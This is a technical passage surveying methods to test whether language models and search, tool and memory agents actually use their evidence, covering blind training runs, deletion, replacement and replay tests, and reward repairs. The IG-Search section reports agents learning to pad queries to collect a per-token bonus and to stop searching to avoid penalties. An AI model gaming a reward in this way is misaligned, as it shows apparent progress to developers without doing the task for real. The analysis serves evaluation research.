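Ye and colleagues then designed training questions that the model couldn't answer without the image. Each image shows labelled points on a coordinate plot, and a typical question asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest point. In one example, the lowest point is at (−1, −1) in the first version of the image and at (6, −1) in the second, so the same question has a different answer for each. The model has to work out which point the question means, a skill the researchers call discovery, before reading the point's position. Half of the questions ask only for the name of the point.

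They trained the 7B model on 2,880 questions about plots with 8 or 12 points and tested it on new plots with 20. The normal runs received the image. The blind runs received a gray image. A third set of runs received the image together with a caption that often contained the answer. The table gives averages for three runs of each kind after 30 steps:

| Training input | Correct answers in training by step 30 | Discovery on new plots | Grounding |
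|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 42.5% | 76.8% |
| Image | 97–99% | 74.8% | 90.7% |
| Image and caption | 97–99% | 54.5% | 81.1% |
| Gray image | 2–5% | 39.5% | 77.2% |

On these questions, blind training recovered none of the improvement in discovery. When the researchers replaced the test images with gray ones, every model in the table scored zero on discovery.

The failure of the blind runs is unsurprising because they almost never earned the reward for a correct answer. It mainly confirms that the questions required the image. The caption runs are more informative because they had the same images as the normal runs and earned just as much reward, yet gained only 12 points in discovery instead of 32. Giving the caption-trained models captions at test didn't close the gap, since they scored at most 65.5%. Putting the evidence in every training example is therefore not enough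 if something else in the input often gives the answer. In a document task, a search snippet or summary placed next to the document might have the same effect.

Training reward was also a poor measure of progress. It was near its maximum by step 13, but discovery on the denser plots kept improving until step 75, and one run eventually reached 87.5% on the new 20-point plots.

Training only on the special questions lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary ViRL39K questions from 50.9% to 41.9% after 30 steps. A mixture with one-third special questions avoided this loss and still produced more than 80% of the gain in discovery. The researchers trained each mixture only once, so small differences between mixtures mean little.

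### Blind training on physics problems

Xiang and colleagues found even larger blind gains in physics. They built a benchmark, SeePhys Pro, with four versions of each of its 1,000 problems. The first is all text. The second moves the structure of the physical system into a diagram, the third adds the labels and values to the diagram, and the fourth puts the entire problem in an image.

The training set was about 8,000 other physics problems that GPT-5-mini had judged to need their images. Normal training raised Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy from 9.9% to 18.3% on the text version and from 6.4% to 10.8% on the fully visual version. Training with every image blacked out raised accuracy slightly more, to 20.9% and 13.0%, though the differences between the two runs are small enough that they could be due to chance. Checking each problem individually for whether it needed its image had not produced a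 dataset that required a model to learn from images.

The accuracy gap between the text and visual versions grew from 3.5 points to 7.5 after normal training and 7.9 after blind training. The researchers take this as a sign that training didn't fix the models' difficulty with visual information. That seems right, but the gap grew mostly because both scores nearly doubled, so it doesn't show that the models got worse at reading images. Visual accuracy was 65% of text accuracy before training, 59% after normal training and 62% after blind training.

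The gains in the blind runs came from the text that remained in the problems. When the researchers deleted 25% of the training text, blind training still improved MathVerse accuracy by about 27 points at its peak, but when they deleted all of it, the gain was almost zero. Deleting only the numbers, formulas or answer options reduced some of the gains but usually didn't eliminate them, so no one type of text accounts for the effect.

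The gains also appeared when the researchers blacked out only some of the training images, so they don't depend on every image being black. Learning the answer format doesn't fully explain them either. After Qwen2.5-VL-7B had reached 90% of the possible format reward, its accuracy on a school mathematics test rose another 21.2 points in normal training and 19.1 in blind training. On MathVerse, the corresponding gains were 9.6 and 3.9 points, so the images seem to have mattered more there.

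Xiang and colleagues describe the remaining textual cues as shortcuts, but they also think much of the gain came from better general problem solving, such as choosing the right physical law. That improvement is useful to someone who wants a model to be good at physics, but it would be misleading for the developer to report it as progress in reading diagrams.

### Controls that leave out a comparison

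Researchers sometimes remove the evidence in a way that only partly tests whether training could be passed without it. In *Diversity Over Frequency*, Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) took an agent that can zoom in on parts of an image and trained it further with reinforcement learning on 1,200 questions about the three-dimensional layout of scenes. During normal training, its accuracy rose to 59.2%, while the share of attempts in which it zoomed in fell from about 20% to about 2%. An otherwise identical agent, barred from zooming in both training and testing, reached 58.1%.

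Kim and colleagues conclude that early use of the tool helped the agent learn, even though it later stopped using it. The result is compatible with that, but the 1.1-point difference is small and might disappear if the training runs were repeated. Banning the tool in both training and testing also mixes the effect of learning without it with the effect of being tested without it. The normal agent still zoomed in during about 2% of its attempts, and these could in principle account for the difference. Testing the normal agent with the tool banned would show whether they do.

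We can conclude little from the ban about whether tools are useful in general. The agent had already learned to zoom before the experiment began. Zooming also only shows it more detail from an image it already has, while a search tool can return facts that are not in the input.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) removed an unusual kind of evidence, a language model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing a text). Some researchers try to understand a model by passing its activations to a second model, which answers questions about them in words. A benchmark might give the first model a text about the United States and ask the second for the country's currency. A correct answer seems to show that the second model found the currency in the activations.

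Li and colleagues gave a model the original text and the question, but no activations. Llama 3 averaged 64% correct across six kinds of question. It also averaged 64% when given activations and trained to interpret them, and 38% with a method that needs no such training. Another model, Ministral, averaged 68%, 61% and 27% in the same three conditions. A model could therefore do well on the benchmark without seeing any activations, although for Llama 3 the trained method did better on the two sets of questions about athletes.

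This control shows that the benchmark doesn't require activations, but the trained describer may still have used them, and may even have recovered the original text from them. The control also doesn't show what the describer learned from activations during training. Finding out would take a blind run, in which a describer goes through the same training with the activations blanked out and then receives real ones at test.

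### From images to text

The reasoning behind these tests also applies to evidence other than images. An outcome reward gives the same credit for a correct answer whether the evidence is a diagram or a document, and closed-book scoring works on any question that a model can answer in words. The SNLI results show that a model can also learn much of a task from a text dataset without reading the evidence. Ye and colleagues suggest applying their design rule to agents by making a tool's result determine the answer, but they didn't test this.

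Their percentages, however, may not apply to documents. Geometry and physics problems require a lot of work after the model has read the diagram, so a blind run can still improve the model's other skills. When a question only asks for a fact stated in a document, there may be little to learn except how to find it. The blind share could be much smaller for such questions, or larger if the model already knows many of the facts.

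Lee and colleagues came closest to running this experiment on text. They fine-tuned models on the same instructions with and without passages, so the accuracy gained by including passages is the difference between a normal and a blind run. Converting that difference into a recovery share would be misleading because they started from base models that had never learned to follow instructions, and much of the improvement in both runs may have come from learning to do so.

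A blind run on documents also raises problems that matter less with images. Supervised training gives the model the correct answers, so during a blind run it can memorize facts from the missing documents. The developer should test the model on facts that never appeared in training. Otherwise, recall will look like a skill learned without the documents. If the targets state facts found in neither the model's input nor its earlier training, blind training may also teach it to make unsupported claims.

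The choice of substitute matters during training as well as at test. A gray image is easy to recognize as empty, and on Geometry3K it gave nearly the same result as no image. Unrelated documents would be riskier, because Uzunoglu and colleagues found that training with irrelevant documents makes models depend less on documents in general. A model trained blind with unrelated documents might therefore do badly when given the real ones, which would make the documents in normal training look more valuable than they were. Leaving the documents out avoids teaching the model to ignore them, but the model may then be less used to seeing documents at test.

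These experiments also didn't include the largest current models. The recovery share rose from 52% in the 3B model to 78% in the 7B model, but two sizes, one with a single pair of runs, don't establish a trend. A developer can start with short normal and blind runs on a sample of the training questions, repeat each with several random seeds, and run replacement tests on both trained models. If the blind model follows edited documents as well as the normal one does, the documents in training probably did little to teach the normal model to follow them.

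## Testing search, tool-use and memory agents

The developer chooses the documents in a model's prompt, but an agent finds much of its evidence itself, so changing one result can change what it looks for next. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) describes an agent that had to name the political party of the sixth governor of Hawaii. Its first search returned a passage that said Linda Lingle had held that office but didn't mention her party. The agent included her name in its next query, which found her party.

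Deleting the first passage just before the agent answers would probably change nothing, because the party is already in the input, but deleting it before the second search would leave the agent without a name to look up. So the timing of the deletion affects whether the agent seems to need the passage.

Agents also write reasoning between steps, and this text stays in their input. If an agent notes that Lingle was a Republican, it can still answer the question after the developer deletes every passage.

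### How copied notes hide the use of evidence

Suppose a user asks in which city the maker of the Arden pump has its head office. Both the pump and its maker are invented, so the agent can't answer from memory. It takes two steps:

| Step | Query | Result | The agent's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arden pump manufacturer | Holt makes the Arden pump. | The maker is Holt. |
| 2 | Holt head office | Holt moved its head office to Leicester in March. | Holt's head office is in Leicester, so I can answer. |

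The developer then rescores the answer "Leicester" after deleting different parts of this history:

| Text deleted just before the answer | Probability of "Leicester" | Likelihood gain from the deleted text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | |
| Both results | 0.96 | 0.01 nats |
| Both results and both notes | 0.05 | 2.97 nats |

The agent got the city from the second result and copied it into a note, so deleting only the results makes it look as if the agent ignored them. The small gain shows only that the agent no longer needed the results when it answered.

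Deleting the notes as well exposes the dependence, but it could also change the answer by removing any plans, calculations and conclusions that the agent worked out for itself. Some evidence may also remain in the queries, such as the maker's name in "Holt head office".

The developer can instead change one result and replay everything after it. If the developer edits the second result to read "Norwich", an agent that uses its evidence writes a new note and answers "Norwich". If the developer edits the first result to name Reed as the maker, the agent should search for Reed's head office, so the search index needs a document that gives its location. Replay lets the change affect the agent's own notes and queries. It takes more computation than rescoring an answer, and runs can differ by chance, so the developer should also replay the unedited history several times.

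### Deletion and replacement in Search-G1

Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Search-G1*, trained 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models to answer questions by searching Wikipedia up to four times. They used two labels to distinguish necessary searches from redundant ones. The closed-book label records whether the current model answers the question correctly when it can't search. For the evidence-deletion label, they stopped the agent just before it answered, deleted the retrieved text but kept the agent's queries and reasoning, and had it answer again. This label records whether the answer changes.

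This deletion keeps the agent's reasoning, so an agent that copied evidence into its notes could be wrongly labelled as neglecting it. Cheng and colleagues checked for this by deleting the intermediate reasoning too. The two versions of the test gave the same label about 95% of the time on Natural Questions and on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several articles. For the 3B model on Natural Questions, also deleting the reasoning raised the share of answers that changed only from 72.4% to 74.7%. Copied notes therefore had little effect on the results, but the trained agents wrote only about 80 tokens per question on Natural Questions. The effect could be much larger for an agent that keeps pages of notes.

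An answer can also stay the same after both kinds of deletion because the model already knows it. The researchers therefore evaluated the trained agents with a replacement test. They took questions that an agent had answered correctly after searching, put a different name or value in the retrieved documents, and generated a new answer. Their main score, D-Inv, is the share of answers that stay the same, so lower is better. The table compares the starting models, prompted to search, with models trained in two ways. The version of Search-R1 used here adds a bonus for correct answers given without searching.

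| Model | Training | Old answer kept, Natural Questions | Old answer kept, 2WikiMultiHopQA | Accuracy, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | None | 6.9% | 8.5% | 25.0% |
| 3B | Search-R1 | 4.9% | 5.8% | 35.2% |
| 3B | Search-G1 | 3.4% | 3.1% | 45.3% |
| 7B | None | 6.1% | 7.9% | 35.2% |
| 7B | Search-R1 | 4.6% | 5.0% | 41.7% |
| 7B | Search-G1 | 2.8% | 2.6% | 51.2% |

Search-R1 training lowered the share of old answers even though it rewards correct answers but not the use of evidence. This suggests that such rewards don't always teach agents to neglect what they find. On Natural Questions, Search-G1 lowered the share further, by 1.5 points at 3B (95% interval 0.5 to 2.5) and 1.8 at 7B (0.8 to 2.8). At 3B, it beat the best of the other trained methods by only 0.4 points, which could be chance.

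The questions in these comparisons can differ between agents, because each rate covers only the questions that agent used search on and got right. Search-G1 training encourages agents to answer familiar questions without searching, which removes some of the questions on which memory is most likely to override a document. That could lower D-Inv even if the agent reads no better than before.

Cheng and colleagues warn that a changed answer does not prove the agent used the evidence soundly. D-Inv falls whether the agent reasoned from the edited document, copied a name from it without reasoning, or failed because the edit confused it.

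Another score suggests that a low rate of old answers can hide many wrong ones. It gives a searched answer 1 point for adopting the replacement, 0.6 for changing to something else, and 0.3 for keeping the old answer. On 1,024 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, Search-G1's searched answers averaged 0.655. If about 3% kept the old answer, as on the full test set, then only about 16% adopted the replacement and about 81% changed to something else.

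People also judged whether the retrieved text supported 180 correct answers from each 3B agent. It fully supported 40.0% of answers from the untrained agent, 47.2% from Search-R1 and 73.3% from Search-G1. This is good evidence that the Search-G1 agent found the text it needed more often, although an agent can still answer from memory when it has retrieved the right text.

### A reward for depending on evidence

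Cheng and colleagues built these labels into the training reward. Rerunning every searched attempt without its evidence could require as many extra answers as the training attempts themselves. They instead trained two small classifiers to predict the labels from the model's internal activations. Let $b$ be the predicted probability that the model can answer closed-book, and $d$ the predicted probability that deleting the evidence would change the answer. The reward is

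$$r = \begin{cases} -0.1 & \text{invalid output} \\ 0.05 & \text{wrong answer} \\ 1 + 0.6\,d\,(1-b) - 0.02\,c & \text{correct, with search} \\ 1 + 0.5\,b & \text{correct, without search} \end{cases}$$

where $c$ is 1 if the agent searched more than once and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the model probably can't answer a question closed-book ($b = 0.1$). A correct answer earns 1.486 if it follows one search and depends on the evidence ($d = 0.9$), and 1.05 if the model doesn't search. On a question the model probably knows ($b = 0.9$), a correct answer earns 1.45 without a search, and 1.012 if the model searches once and then answers from memory ($d = 0.2$). A plain outcome reward would give all four answers 1.

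GRPO partly undoes this design. If every attempt in a group is correct and has the same search cost, the factor $(1-b)$ shrinks the differences between their rewards equally, and GRPO cancels it by dividing by the standard deviation of those rewards. Training then favours evidence-dependent answers as strongly on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones. The factor weakens this preference only when the attempts also differ in some other way, for example when some of them skip the search.

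The classifiers also go out of date as the model changes. After 150 updates on 2WikiMultiHopQA, the original closed-book classifiers were no better than guessing. The original evidence classifiers ranked a dependent answer above an independent one only about 60% of the time. Refitting both on 300 questions, nominally every 25 updates, kept the closed-book figure at about 80% and the evidence figure at about 88%.

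Removing the evidence term from the reward lowered the 3B model's accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA only from 36.8% to 35.4%. Search-G1's advantage over Search-R1 seems mostly limited to the dataset it was trained on. After training on Natural Questions, it was 10.1 points more accurate on that dataset, but its lead on three other datasets was at most 0.8 points and could be due to chance.

### Removing one document and replaying the search

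Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used replay to study every document that a Qwen2.5-7B agent read while answering questions from HotpotQA. Each search showed the agent up to ten passages. The researchers removed one passage, kept everything before that step, and let the agent continue. They combined the resulting changes from the original run in final answer quality, relevance of the next search's results, and number of turns into one score. They also gave a model the question with each passage alone and measured how much the passage improved the answer.

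Over 23,322 removals, the two measures had a correlation of −0.026, so a passage's value on its own barely predicted its value to the agent. In 35.7% of cases, the passage didn't help on its own, but removing it made the run worse by the combined score. The researchers call these passages bridge evidence. A developer who tests an agent's documents one at a time, outside the search, would miss passages like the one about Lingle.

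The 35.7% figure adds almost nothing to the correlation. Only 3.3% of passages helped on their own, and 36.85% had a positive replay score, so 35.6% would fall in the bridge group (0.967 × 0.3685) even if the two measures were unrelated. The researchers also make this point. When they used search-ranking scores instead of the separate model, and kept only the cases where two such scores agreed, the bridge group was 27.2%.

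Some of the positive scores may also be noise. On average, answers were about 0.02 better on a 0-to-1 scale after a removal, so the harmful and helpful effects roughly cancelled. This could happen if many removals simply led the agent to take different steps. A developer can estimate the noise by removing a passage that can't matter, or reordering the passages, and counting how often the run changes anyway.

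The researchers think bridge passages work by supplying names for the next query. Names concentrated in relevant passages appeared in the next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant ones. However, names from bridge passages did not appear more often than names from passages classed as useless, so this part of the explanation remains unproven.

Replay can also make an agent appear to ignore a passage when it has already read the same fact in an earlier one. In the Hawaii run, an early passage described Lingle as the first Republican governor since 1962, so removing a later passage about Lingle's party would change nothing. To test whether the agent uses the fact, the developer has to change it in every result that states it.

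### Replaying a decision

Replay can test an agent's actions as well as its evidence. In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) return an agent to a saved point, restore its tools to their earlier state, and run both the action it chose and a feasible alternative. The same fixed model finishes both runs. The difference in their final scores estimates the value of the chosen action. A run scores 1 only if both the answer and the full set of supporting passages are correct.

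This tests whether the action was useful, not whether the agent used what the action returned. A search can have no measured value because the alternative finds the same passage, even if the agent uses that passage.

Replaying every action is expensive, so the researchers predict each action's value, replay a random selection, and correct the predictions:

$$\hat\Delta = d + \frac{S}{q}(D - d)$$

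Here $d$ is the predicted value, $q$ is the chance that an action is selected for replay, $S$ is 1 if it is selected and 0 if not, and $D$ is the difference measured by the replay. Suppose $d$ is 0.2, $q$ is 0.25, and $D$ would be 0. The estimate is −0.6 when the action is replayed and 0.2 when it isn't. Weighted by their probabilities, these average to zero, which is the correct value. A developer could use the same method to estimate the average effect of editing an agent's results without replaying every edit. The individual estimates are noisy, so the average of a small sample can still be far from the true value.

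Meng and colleagues trained agents with these estimates and tested them on edited evidence not used in training. The agents kept the supported answer in 92.21% of cases after a paraphrase. After edits that changed the meaning, they responded properly, by changing their answer or declining to answer, in 69.36% of cases, compared with 63.78% for an agent trained with the same access to replays.

An agent that never read its evidence could also pass the paraphrase test, so the 92.21% alone isn't evidence against neglect. Not all the failures on the other edits are due to neglect, either. When told that not all six sensors had passed, the trained agent concluded that some had passed, which doesn't follow. It had read the edited sentence but drawn the wrong inference from it. It responded properly to only 62.25% of edits of this kind, which change the scope of a claim.

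Replay needs an exact copy of the tools' earlier state. Developers can't simply restore that state after an agent has sent an email or used a live website, so they need a simulated version of the service.

Comparing an agent before and after fine-tuning is harder because the two checkpoints search differently and so read different evidence. The developer can save histories from the starting agent, edit a result, and have both checkpoints continue from the same point. Repeating this with histories from the fine-tuned agent guards against favoring the checkpoint that produced the histories. Fixed histories don't capture changes in how the agent searches, as with fixed passages in the citation comparison of search agents, so the developer should also compare complete runs. Banning the tool, as in the experiment with the agent that could zoom in on images, would not show how either checkpoint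 uses a result.

### Memories that agents retrieve but don't use

An agent with memory may receive a fact some time before it needs it. In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) built tasks in which a user states a fact in one session, such as an agreed refund, and sometimes revises it in another. In a later session, the agent must put the current value into a tool call. A program checks that the value appears nowhere else. In the first experiments, agents without memory completed none of these tasks. In a larger study of three models, they completed at most 5% of the tasks with revised facts, so nearly all the tasks required memory.

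One memory system retrieved the past records closest in meaning to the current task. With GPT-4.1 mini as the agent, it retrieved the current value in 55 tests that involved a revised fact. The agent did not act on that value in 25 of them (45%, with a margin of error of about 13 points).

In some of those 25 failures, the agent probably wasn't ignoring the whole memory. The search-based system often retrieved the old and new values together, with nothing to show which was newer, and the agent sometimes chose the old one. Memory systems that overwrote old facts or rewrote a summary after each session did much better. With them, the agent succeeded in 70% to 100% of tasks with revised facts, depending on the type of task, compared with 35% to 70% with the search-based system.

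The 45% is also probably too high. A program counted a value as used only if it appeared in the tool call, so it could miss a value that the agent had reformatted. A person who checked 100 cases disagreed with the program on seven, and in all seven the program had missed a use. A replacement test would be more direct. The developer could remove the outdated record, change the remaining value, and check whether the tool call changes to match.

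An agent may also read a memory, understand it and decide not to act on it. Given the full history of past sessions, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 75% of customer-support tasks with revised facts, while the three models in the larger study completed all of them. Opus quoted the revised refund but asked for a supervisor's approval, because the only record of the change was its own earlier message repeating what the user had said. That may be sensible caution, but a score based on completed actions counts it as a failure.

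*Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) observed a coding agent without changing its memories. It recorded 8,000 attempts to fix bugs in open-source software, using four setups of three memory systems. Another language model compared each memory with everything the agent could already see, then looked for later actions that reflected something specific to that memory. By this standard, between 51% and 80% of the relevant memories went unused, depending on the system. Redundancy explains only some of this, because 48% to 90% of the unused memories contained something new to the agent.

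Success rates showed almost none of this. The agent fixed about 73% of the bugs with or without memory. Of the attempts in which a memory helped, 23.2% still failed, and 5 of the 16 attempts in which a memory misled the agent still succeeded. For 51.8% of the memories the agent acted on, it first did so after the step in which the memory arrived, so checking only the next action would miss about half of the uses.

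These figures don't measure what the agents would have done without the memories. An agent may have used general advice that left no specific trace in its actions, or taken an action that matched a memory but that it would have taken anyway. Removing a memory at the point where it arrived and replaying the rest of the run several times would help distinguish these cases.

### Separating three faults in tool use

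An agent that handles tools badly may call a tool for the wrong reason, fail to use its result, or understand the result and then act wrongly. The developer needs a different test for each fault:

| Suspected fault | What to change | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Calling the tool for the wrong reason | An irrelevant cue in the user's request | How often the agent calls the tool |
| Failing to use the result | The deciding fact in the result | Whether later queries, actions or answers change |
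| Acting wrongly on a result it understood | Whether the result is useful or supports the action | Both the agent's judgment of the result and its next action |

*Spurious Tool Use* tests whether agents call tools for the wrong reason. The researchers trained agents on factual questions and mathematics problems, and added a meaningless label to every factual question. The label later triggered needless searches on mathematics problems, but accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 83.0% even where this effect was largest.

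An outcome reward does little to discourage such calls, because the agent can discard the search result and still answer correctly. On these problems, the agent is right to discard the result, and its mistake is making the call. A developer who counted every unused result as evidence neglect would therefore misdiagnose the problem.

The habit formed only for search, which the agents had learned to use well. Their accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while their mathematics hardly improved. Labels that suggested code did little to increase the use of code on factual questions. The researchers varied the share of factual questions for only one label. The habit was clear when at least 80% of the training questions with that label were factual, and largely absent at 70%. Penalizing each call that another language model judged unnecessary almost eliminated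 the habit. Each result comes from a single training run, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents use results by giving them tasks such as issuing a refund. A program recorded whether the agent had seen every required fact about the right item before it acted. Reading the amount of one charge didn't count as seeing the amount of another, even if the two matched. In tasks with a single action, agents that acted did so too early in 37% to 67% of runs, depending on the model and the software running it. When they acted after seeing all the required facts, nine of the ten setups succeeded 93% to 100% of the time. This suggests that most of these failures came from not gathering the evidence rather than from misusing it.

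Lin and colleagues also changed the tool results directly. In 43 tasks, they made a deciding record unavailable to three agents. The agents became 37 to 45 percentage points less likely to act, but still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of runs. In 65 of the 66 runs with an action, the agent had called the tool that should have supplied the record, so a log of tool calls would have made the agents look careful. In the 22 tasks where the researchers changed a record so that it ruled out the action, the rate of action fell further, by 55 to 70 points.

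These reductions show that the agents responded to their evidence, but not why they still acted in the other runs. An agent may not have noticed that the record was missing, or it may have noticed and acted anyway. When the researchers put the relevant tool responses directly in front of the agents, one agent acted in 13 of the 43 tasks, down from 23. The reductions for the other two were smaller and could be chance. Lin and colleagues point out that such tests show what evidence an agent had available, not what it relied on internally.

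*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* comes closer to separating understanding from action. The researchers made a search tool return irrelevant passages and, in a separate copy of the conversation, asked the agent whether each result was useful. The agents judged 97% to 100% of these passages useless. Yet after five such judgments in a row, five of the seven agents rarely stopped searching to answer, doing so on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and chose to answer only one. When the researchers forced it to answer then, it got 114 right.

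The researchers compared agents' decisions to stop at the same step, because useless results accumulate over time and an agent may stop merely because time is running out. An agent that acts on its judgments should be more likely to stop if every result so far was useless than if an earlier one was useful. The four open models they tested were 2 to 11 points less likely to stop. Useful evidence is also a good reason to stop and answer, so the researchers estimated the effects of useful and useless results separately. For the three smaller models, each additional useless result still slightly lowered the chance of stopping.

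Telling the smaller models how many steps they had left made them answer more often, but mostly at the last step. When the researchers doubled the limit from eight actions to sixteen, the models waited for the new deadline. But forcing an answer after five useless results raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate from 50.1% to 59.8% across several patterns of tool failure. If a developer had recorded only the agents' actions, the continued searching would have looked like a failure to notice that the results were useless.

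## Repairing the training and testing again

The right repair depends on what the tests found. If the starting model can answer most training examples closed-book, the developer should change the data. If the reward for a recalled answer is as high as for one taken from the evidence, the developer should change the reward. A developer who can't do much retraining can weaken the layers that seem to supply memorized facts. A model that follows edited documents well needs no repair, even if its likelihood gains are small.

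The simplest changes to the data are to filter out examples that are easy to predict without the evidence and to add documents that contradict the model's memory. Both helped in experiments by Goyal and colleagues, with some loss of performance on ordinary benchmarks.

### Training on ConFiQA's altered passages

ConFiQA has three parts, each with 6,000 questions. The first asks about a single altered fact, the second requires several steps of reasoning that include one altered fact, and the third requires several steps that include more than one. Context-DPO, a training method from the same researchers, uses pairs of replies to a question about an altered passage, one that follows the passage and one that repeats what the model remembers. Training makes the first reply more likely relative to the second.

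*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) compares Context-DPO with ParamMute, a method that changes the model's internal balance. The figures are the percentage of answers that exactly matched the answer in the passage. SQuAD's passages are unaltered.

| Model | Repair | ConFiQA, one fact | ConFiQA, several steps | ConFiQA, several altered facts | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 49.0 | 41.3 | 22.5 | 46.0 |
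| Llama 3.1 8B | Context-DPO | 76.7 | 66.9 | 67.7 | 45.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ParamMute | 73.2 | 61.2 | 60.9 | 48.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 64.2 | 55.1 | 50.2 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Context-DPO | 63.9 | 55.0 | 50.1 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | ParamMute | 83.7 | 79.4 | 80.2 | 52.1 |

Context-DPO greatly improved Llama's answers on altered passages and left its reading of ordinary ones unchanged. It had almost no effect on Qwen3-8B, either because the method doesn't suit that model or because the training run failed. A developer who relied on the Llama results would not have noticed this.

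The gains are also much smaller when the conflicts arise naturally. In *ParamMute*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a test set called CoFaithfulQA from real passages that contradict the answer a model usually gives from memory. They asked the model each question many times without the passage, and kept the question only if one answer made up at least half the replies and two other language models agreed that this answer conflicted with the passage. On ConFiQA's single-fact questions, Context-DPO raised the share of Llama 3 replies that matched the passage from 26.2% to 81.8%. On the six datasets in CoFaithfulQA, the change ranged from a loss of 3.1 points to a gain of 9.2.

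Ordinary supervised fine-tuning reached 78.0% on the same ConFiQA questions, so a developer should try it before building pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

### Weakening the layers that supply memories

ParamMute starts from the observation that feed-forward layers seem to store many of a model's facts. Huang and colleagues measured the share of active neurons in each of these layers while Llama 3 8B gave answers that agreed or conflicted with the passage. In some middle and later layers, more neurons were active for the conflicting answers. Switching these layers off made the conflicting answers less likely, which suggests that the layers help produce them.

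The method switches off eight of the model's 32 feed-forward layers and then fine-tunes what remains. One part of the training loss rewards correct answers from the passage. The other is

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\left(0,\ \gamma - \left[\log p(a \mid q, e) - \log p(a \mid q)\right]\right)$$

The expression in square brackets is the likelihood gain, so the loss is zero once the gain reaches the margin $\gamma$. The model can raise the gain by making the answer more likely with the passage or less likely without it. With a margin of 1 nat, the loss can reach zero only if the closed-book probability is at most 0.37, because the probability with the passage cannot exceed 1. A model that gives "Leeds" a probability of 0.90 from memory, however well it reads, could reach zero loss only by becoming less sure of "Leeds" without the passage.

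Averaged over CoFaithfulQA, ParamMute raised the share of replies that matched the passage from 63.4% to 69.5% and lowered the share that matched memory from 10.9% to 6.2%. Supervised fine-tuning alone achieved 67.8% and 6.8%, so ParamMute's advantage over this much simpler repair was small. Switching off the layers without any further training achieved 68.6% and 6.3%, which is useful to a developer who has the weights but little compute.

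Switching off too many layers does harm; with ten off, the share of replies that matched the passage dropped sharply, probably because those layers do more than store facts. ParamMute also made correct answers extremely improbable without a passage. The test used questions that the model already tended to get wrong closed-book, so this doesn't prove that it lost facts it knew, but it is a good reason to check. CoFaithfulQA's passages are always right, so it can't show whether the model now relies on passages too much.

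### IG-Search

Search-G1 adds a bonus for answers that seem to depend on the evidence. *IG-Search* goes further and computes its reward directly from a likelihood test. For the agent's search number $t$, the reward is based on

$$\text{IG}_t = \log p(a^* \mid C_t) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log p(a^* \mid C_t^{(j)})$$

Here $a^*$ is the gold answer and $C_t$ is the agent's history up to and including the results of this search. Each $C_t^{(j)}$ is the same history, but with those results and the agent's summary of them replaced by the results and summary from a random search on another question. The researchers used three random replacements and averaged log-probabilities over the answer's tokens. In one example, a search for the father of experimental psychology returned a passage that also named that man's own father, Maximilian Wundt, who was the answer. The name's log-probability was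 −1.82 with the real results and −3.54 with random ones, a gain of 1.72 nats per token.

The bonus applies only to the words of the search query, since these determine which documents come back. The agent can learn from it even when every attempt at a question fails, because one failed attempt may still include a better search than another. At the start of training, all attempts failed on about 58% of the questions.

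Across seven sets of questions, Qwen2.5-3B answered 43.0% correctly after IG-Search training and 40.5% after similar training without this reward (both averages of three runs). The corresponding figures for the 7B model were 47.6% and 45.5%. The researchers also changed parts of the method on the 3B model, with these results:

| Version of IG-Search | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 43.0% |
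| Compare with the lowest-ranked results for the same query | 41.4% |
| Compare with no results at all | 40.3% |
| Count gains and losses close to zero | 41.6% |
| Apply penalties at full strength | 39.1% |
| Don't divide the bonus by query length | 40.8% |
| Leave out the reward | 40.3% |

A reward based on comparing real results with an empty input worked no better than no reward. The researchers attribute this to the difference in length, which can also distort likelihood tests, but they did not vary length separately.

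Gains are misleading when the agent already knows the answer. One agent knew when the Eiffel Tower was completed, and its search found a passage that mentioned both 1887 and 1889. The extra date made the agent slightly less sure of 1889, so the gain was −0.24 even though the query was good. IG-Search sets all values between −0.5 and 0.5 to zero, which removes such cases. But an agent that ignores useful documents will also have gains near zero, so the reward does not discourage neglect on the questions where memory competes most with the evidence.

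Negative values caused a different problem, because an agent can avoid the penalty for a bad search by not searching. When the researchers applied the penalties at full strength, the average number of searches fell steadily towards one per question, and accuracy ended below that of training without the reward. With penalties at a tenth of that strength, the agent settled at about 1.85 searches per question.

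Longer queries also earned a larger total bonus, because the bonus goes to every token. At the researchers' weight of 0.3, a gain of 1.5 nats gives each token a bonus of 0.45. The total is 2.25 for a 5-token query and 9 for a 20-token query, even if both retrieve the same documents. Agents learned to write abnormally long queries until the researchers divided the bonus by the query's length.

IG-Search rewards an agent for finding useful documents, not for using them. It calculates the bonus from the gold answer rather than the answer the agent writes, so an agent could get the whole bonus for a good query and then answer from memory.

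### Three related rewards

Other researchers have built rewards from similar comparisons. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, introduced IGPO, which rewards an agent for each turn that makes the correct answer more likely. Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, train models that receive their documents in the prompt. Guo and colleagues call their method for search agents CIPO. The methods differ in the text they score and in the inputs they compare:

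| Method | Text it scores | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| IG-Search | The gold answer | Real search results or random ones |
| IGPO | The gold answer | After a turn or before it |
| CTRL-RAG | The model's own answer | All documents, or all except the most important supporting one |
| CIPO | The agent's next reasoning and query | The latest results visible or masked |

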